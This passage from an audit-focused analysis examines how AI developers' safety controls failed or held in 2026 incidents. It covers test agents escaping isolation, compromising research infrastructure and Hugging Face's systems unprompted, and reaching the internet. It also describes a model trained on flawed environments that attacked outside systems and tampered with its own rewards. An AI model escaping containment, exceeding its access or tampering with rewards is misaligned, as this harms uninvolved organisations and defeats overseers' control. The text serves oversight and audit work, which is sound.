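The break-out that prompted Anthropic's search happened earlier in July, during OpenAI's security tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

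日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the agents had misused an internal service that supplied software to the test environments. The service became unstable and stopped working on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day. The breakdown, rather than an alert about the agents, therefore seems to have drawn attention to the problem. An assessor could have raised the problem earlier by asking which services the supposedly separate environments shared and whether any of those services could reach the internet.

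OpenAI noticed a second break-out much sooner. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. An auditor who checked only whether the alert worked would have passed the control and missed the delay in stopping the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

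日本時事新聞 reports that a central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds don't include the time a person takes to decide to give the order. OpenAI also stops a job automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An auditor could test both arrangements by staging a harmless breach and timing how long it takes for the model to be stopped.

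*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research that found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents in July.

### OpenAI's safety cases and release reviews

In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its original policy on severe risks, largely written in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Internal auditors could have found full compliance with that policy and still missed the danger, because its criteria were out of date.

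OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, which it tests beforehand.

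The review before staff use is important because a model can take more actions once it moves from a sealed environment to the company's live systems, even if the model itself hasn't changed. An organisation that reviewed only new models or public releases would miss this increase.

An internal Safety Advisory Group can check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In the IIA's three lines model, the advisory group resembles the second line and the committee belongs to the governing body. Internal auditors would have a separate job. They could, for example, choose several models that staff had begun using and check that each was reviewed before staff began using it and that the review's conditions were met in practice.

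OpenAI also wants to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised and defensible argument that a system would be acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. An impact assessment can list harms and remedies without reaching a verdict, but a safety case needs a conclusion supported by evidence. If Anthropic had written one for its security exercises, it would have needed evidence that the models could not reach the internet, such as the results of a connection test.

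OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A document called a safety case for AI may therefore fall well short of what an aircraft regulator would expect.

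The people who write a safety case may also want the project to go ahead, so someone else should try to refute the case. OpenAI has begun a pilot in which four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which will matter most when an assessor disagrees with the company.

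### Whether the EU's AI Act covers these tests

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers think this exemption covers such tests (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the other side can argue that the exercises were such testing because the models attacked real companies. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and Anthropic meant its exercises to stay inside one. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the organisers' intentions or the actual conditions matter more. Other laws, such as those on data protection, can apply either way.

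OpenAI's governance framework, which covers its duties under the AI Act, applies risk assessments to released models. It extends them to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI did not plan to release the main model in the Hugging Face incident, so a risk process that began only at release would never have covered it. An internal auditor can use the company's own testing rules as criteria, whatever the law requires.

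### Hindsight, disclosure and prevented incidents

After an incident, it is easy to name the test that would have revealed the problem. An auditor who chose 20 of 200 plausible tests at random would include that test only 10% of the time, but professional auditors don't choose at random. A risk-based audit should give priority to a control with no backup, and Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Choosing the connection test therefore depends less on hindsight than choosing the test of an unsolvable exercise.

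Researchers could measure the effect of hindsight by giving auditors the documents that existed before an incident, mixed with documents from projects that had no incident. If 15 of 20 auditors proposed the test that would have revealed the problem, without knowing what had happened, organisations could reasonably expect an audit to include it. If only two did, it would be much harder to blame the original auditors for omitting it.

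The reports are also limited because the companies investigated themselves and decided what to publish. In July, Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. It later agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation, including access to staff, who may share confidential information. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, but the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

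A company that keeps poor records, or never searches them, will find no incidents to report. Four disclosed incidents at Anthropic and none at a competitor could mean that the competitor's agents are safer or that nobody there has looked for incidents. The cases also come from AI developers, mostly from research and testing with unusually capable models, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a bank's invoice agent would fail.

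Incident reports also omit the failures that audits prevented. Anthropic suspects that its quality checks on training environments, the simulated tasks from which a model learns, "may have prevented more severe alignment incidents". In the spring, it stopped changing these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

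Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what the checks might be preventing. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards, and none of the company's ordinary models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that such flaws can make a model more dangerous. But unlike in normal training, every environment was flawed, so the result cannot be used to estimate how many real incidents the checks prevented.

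A cancelled release is similarly hard to count. OpenAI cancelled one in late September, according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, but nobody can know whether the release would have harmed customers.

An organisation can partly count the failures its audits prevent by checking what its own controls block. Suppose the bank's payment system blocks 12 payments to unknown accounts in a month, and staff find that three were fraudulent. The bank could credit its auditors with stopping those three only if an audit finding had led it to introduce or repair the block, so it would need to record why it made each change to its controls.
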